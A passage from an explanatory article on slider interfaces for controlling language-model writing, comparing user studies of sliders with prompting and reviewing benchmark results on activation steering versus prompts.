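| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 people found the sliders less mentally demanding and less frustrating than prompts. They also made more revisions in less time with the sliders, although the system took an average of 15 seconds to respond to each slider move. At 4.5 moves per task, waiting could have taken up about a third of the time, so a faster system might increase the sliders' advantage.

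The sliders took less effort, but not everyone preferred them. Eleven people preferred sliders overall and five preferred typing, a split that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Nine felt more in control with sliders and seven with typing. They split eight to eight on which they would rather use for their own writing. People who favored typing liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted, and several people asked for both. Participants couldn't type in the slider condition, which probably made the sliders feel more restrictive than they would in the full system.

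"Success" here means the participants' own opinion of their texts. Nobody else judged the finished drafts without knowing how they were made, so the study doesn't show whether the quicker revisions were as good.

### Changes people say they wouldn't have requested

After using the sliders, all 16 participants agreed that the labels named things they had wanted to adjust. But 15 disagreed, at least slightly, that they would have thought of such requests when writing a prompt, and the other was neutral. Mallavarapu and Gu take this as evidence that recognising a useful change is easier than thinking of it. One participant wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable but didn't know how to describe that, and liked the "Dissonance" slider.

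Other examples support the idea less well. Before seeing any sliders, one person said a message needed "more seriousness", then recognised "Formality" as what they meant. Another wanted a message "more straight to the point" and chose "Directness". Both had already described the change well enough to put it in a prompt. Participants stated their intentions before seeing the sliders for each task, so the researchers could have counted how often the labels were new to participants, but the researchers report only selected cases.

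In a smaller follow-up, eight new people saw only the labels for the four shared prompts. They said they would have thought of the discovered labels independently in 50 of 96 cases, compared with 65 of 96 for labels that the commercial chatbot GPT-5.6 Luna had suggested for the same prompts. The two sources produced about equally many useful labels (78 discovered and 81 from the chatbot), but 28 of the discovered labels were both useful and unexpected, compared with 16 of the chatbot's. Looking for variation in the drafts seems to find less obvious controls, though asking a chatbot for slider names works nearly as well for the obvious ones.

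### When a slider has the wrong label

A discovered slider can get a poor name in several ways. The second model may identify only one of several differences between the drafts, or choose the wrong end as having more of the quality, which would make the slider work backwards. The check for duplicates is also crude. It treats any two labels that share four letters in a row as the same, so it would remove "informative" as a duplicate of "formality".

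Some labels in the study don't name a quality that a text can have more of. Two of the 12 shared sliders were called "Tone" and "Atmosphere", and users can't tell from either word what moving the slider to the right will do. With such sliders, they have to rely on the sample text at each end.

Participants nevertheless rated the labels as fairly accurate, with a median of 5 out of 7 and no rating below 4. They were less sure that a slider changed only what its label described. Those ratings ranged from 3 to 7 with a median of 4.5, which wasn't significantly above the neutral point (p = 0.074). Side effects may therefore have been a more noticeable problem than wrong labels. But Mallavarapu and Gu give no count of mislabelled sliders and leave an independent check of the labels to future work.

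Users could cope with a bad label by reading the sample text, comparing drafts in a view that highlights every change, setting the slider back to zero, or ignoring it, but none of these corrects the label. Thirteen of 16 people used the comparison view with the sliders, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they checked the labels instead of trusting them. However, 11 of 16 also used it when typing instructions, where there were no labels to check. Most of them probably just wanted to see what had changed.

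The closest thing to a fix is a field where users can type their own label. Llama-3-8B-Instruct turns the label into two opposing descriptions for the current prompt. Qwen then writes text following each description, and the difference between the average activations for the two becomes a new slider. This takes about 19 seconds, whereas participants in the 3D trial by Wang and colleagues waited 12 minutes for each slider.

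Five of the 16 participants used this field, which shows some demand for missing controls. It is unclear how well the new sliders worked, because the study has no ratings of them and no list of the words people typed. A vector built in 19 seconds may vary considerably with the examples used, since Scherbakov and colleagues found such differences between vectors from two small sets of examples for the same concept. As in the 3D trial, a language model decides what the typed word means, so a user who types "warm" could get a slider for "enthusiastic".

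Having users type a label also removes one of the slider's advantages, because anyone who can name the change could put the same word in a prompt. The new slider then mainly adds control over how much the text changes. Whether it is worth building depends on how well steering works compared with prompting.

### Asking usually works better

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers selected the best steering strength for each concept. A model judge rated the replies using the same score as Scherbakov and colleagues, which combines concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers also measured how well each method detected concepts. In the table, a detection score of 0.94 means that a text with the concept ranks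 above one without it 94% of the time.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The classifier was one of the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering towards it. The budget–luxury slider uses this kind of vector, although Bo and colleagues compared it with the alternatives and found it worked best for their purposes. The tasks were also very different. The concepts in AxBench came from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract qualities.

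Later work has narrowed the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the scores of sparse autoencoder features by using only the features that strongly affect the output. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained steering vectors in a better way and came much closer to the performance of prompting, in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Better labels also improved steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled such features with tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. With these labels, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a method of retraining a model using little compute, but still not as well as prompting. Simpler labels also seem to have made the prompts more effective. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to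 a model that developers trained to follow prompts. They also found that the judge gave some replies a concept score of zero even though they matched the label, so AxBench scores contain some errors.

The kind of label makes a large difference. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested concepts from personality, sentiment and language at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy, a narrower one would be to express it by describing one's own choices, and an exact one would be to use the word "self-authored". The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged from the paper's results for the three subjects.

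| Method | Broad quality | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The vectors did as well as the prompts on broad qualities in this model, but prompts with three examples still did better in the other two models that Xu and colleagues tested. Slider labels such as "formality" and "luxury" are broad, so AxBench probably understates how well steering would work for users of these sliders. However, someone who wants one particular phrase is better off typing it.

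Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar division when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for expressing personality traits, and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. The researchers suggest that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the facts needed for a convincing imitation. A designer can't tell in advance which sliders will work just by checking how clearly the two sets of examples differ, because that didn't predict how well a vector steered.

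In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering also damaged the text much more than prompting did. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover "all trials", which may include the highest of the strengths tested (1 to 20), where coherence fell close to zero. If so, a slider with a sensible maximum would do better. A model assigned all the scores, and the researchers warn that it may favour exaggerated expressions of a trait over realistic ones.

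### Why a prompt does less damage

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations for the same reply with and without a steering prompt. A prompt asking for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while the usual form of activation steering applies the same strength at every token.

They therefore trained a small formula to decide how hard to push at each token:

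new activation = a + α × max(0, a · w + b) × v.

Here α is the overall strength, which a slider could control. Training sets w, b and the vector v so that the result imitates the effect of a prompt. Suppose w is (1, −1) and b is −1. For a token with the activation (3, 1), the middle term is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the program adds the vector at full strength. For a token with the activation (1, 2), the sum is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so the middle term is zero and the program does not change that token.

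The resulting method beat earlier steering methods, especially when replies had to be coherent, and it compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on persona traits. One advantage is that it can learn from only the cases in which the prompt succeeded. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) limits the intervention further and reports that steering briefly, sometimes at a single token, often kept much of the control and did less harm to the model's general abilities. The paper still calls prompting a strong baseline that can offer a better balance between control and quality.

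Most of these comparisons rely on model judges. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) instead compared models' judgements of which things are similar with people's. Prompting brought the models closest to people when grouping things by kind, but it had no such advantage when grouping them by size.

### The slider and the steering are separate choices

The technical results are compatible with people liking sliders, because the two kinds of study compare different things. AxBench measures which method changes a reply best when someone has already named the concept and a language model has written the prompt. A user may not know what to ask for, may describe it badly, or may want only slightly more of it. A slider shows the user a possible change, lets them choose how much of it to apply, and is easy to undo. Its setting can also carry over between conversations,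 as participants in the study by Bo and colleagues expected.

None of these advantages requires steering the activations. A slider could rewrite the prompt, for instance from "slightly formal" to "very formal". Mallavarapu and Gu describe a system, Malleable Prompting, that converts a user's typed preferences into sliders and menus. Neither user study compared sliders that steer activations with prompt-based sliders. The savings in effort could therefore come entirely from having sliders, in which case prompts might be the better way to implement them. Activation steering might still have the advantage of finer gradations than words allow, but neither study tested that.

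The samples are too small to settle even the simpler question of which method people prefer. Eight of 16 people would rather use sliders for their own writing, but the true share among similar people could be from about 25% to 75%. All 16 had written prompts before, and 13 used AI for writing or editing every day. People who struggle with prompts might gain more from sliders, or they might find labels like "Dissonance" harder to interpret.

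The models were also small, with 9 billion parameters in one study and 4 billion in the other. In AxBench, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 with the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 with the 9-billion one, while the score for the best trained vector fell from 0.57 to 0.52. If larger models continue to follow instructions better, prompting will become less frustrating and the difference in effort may shrink. But a more capable model wouldn't necessarily help someone who doesn't know what change to ask for, unless it also suggested changes.
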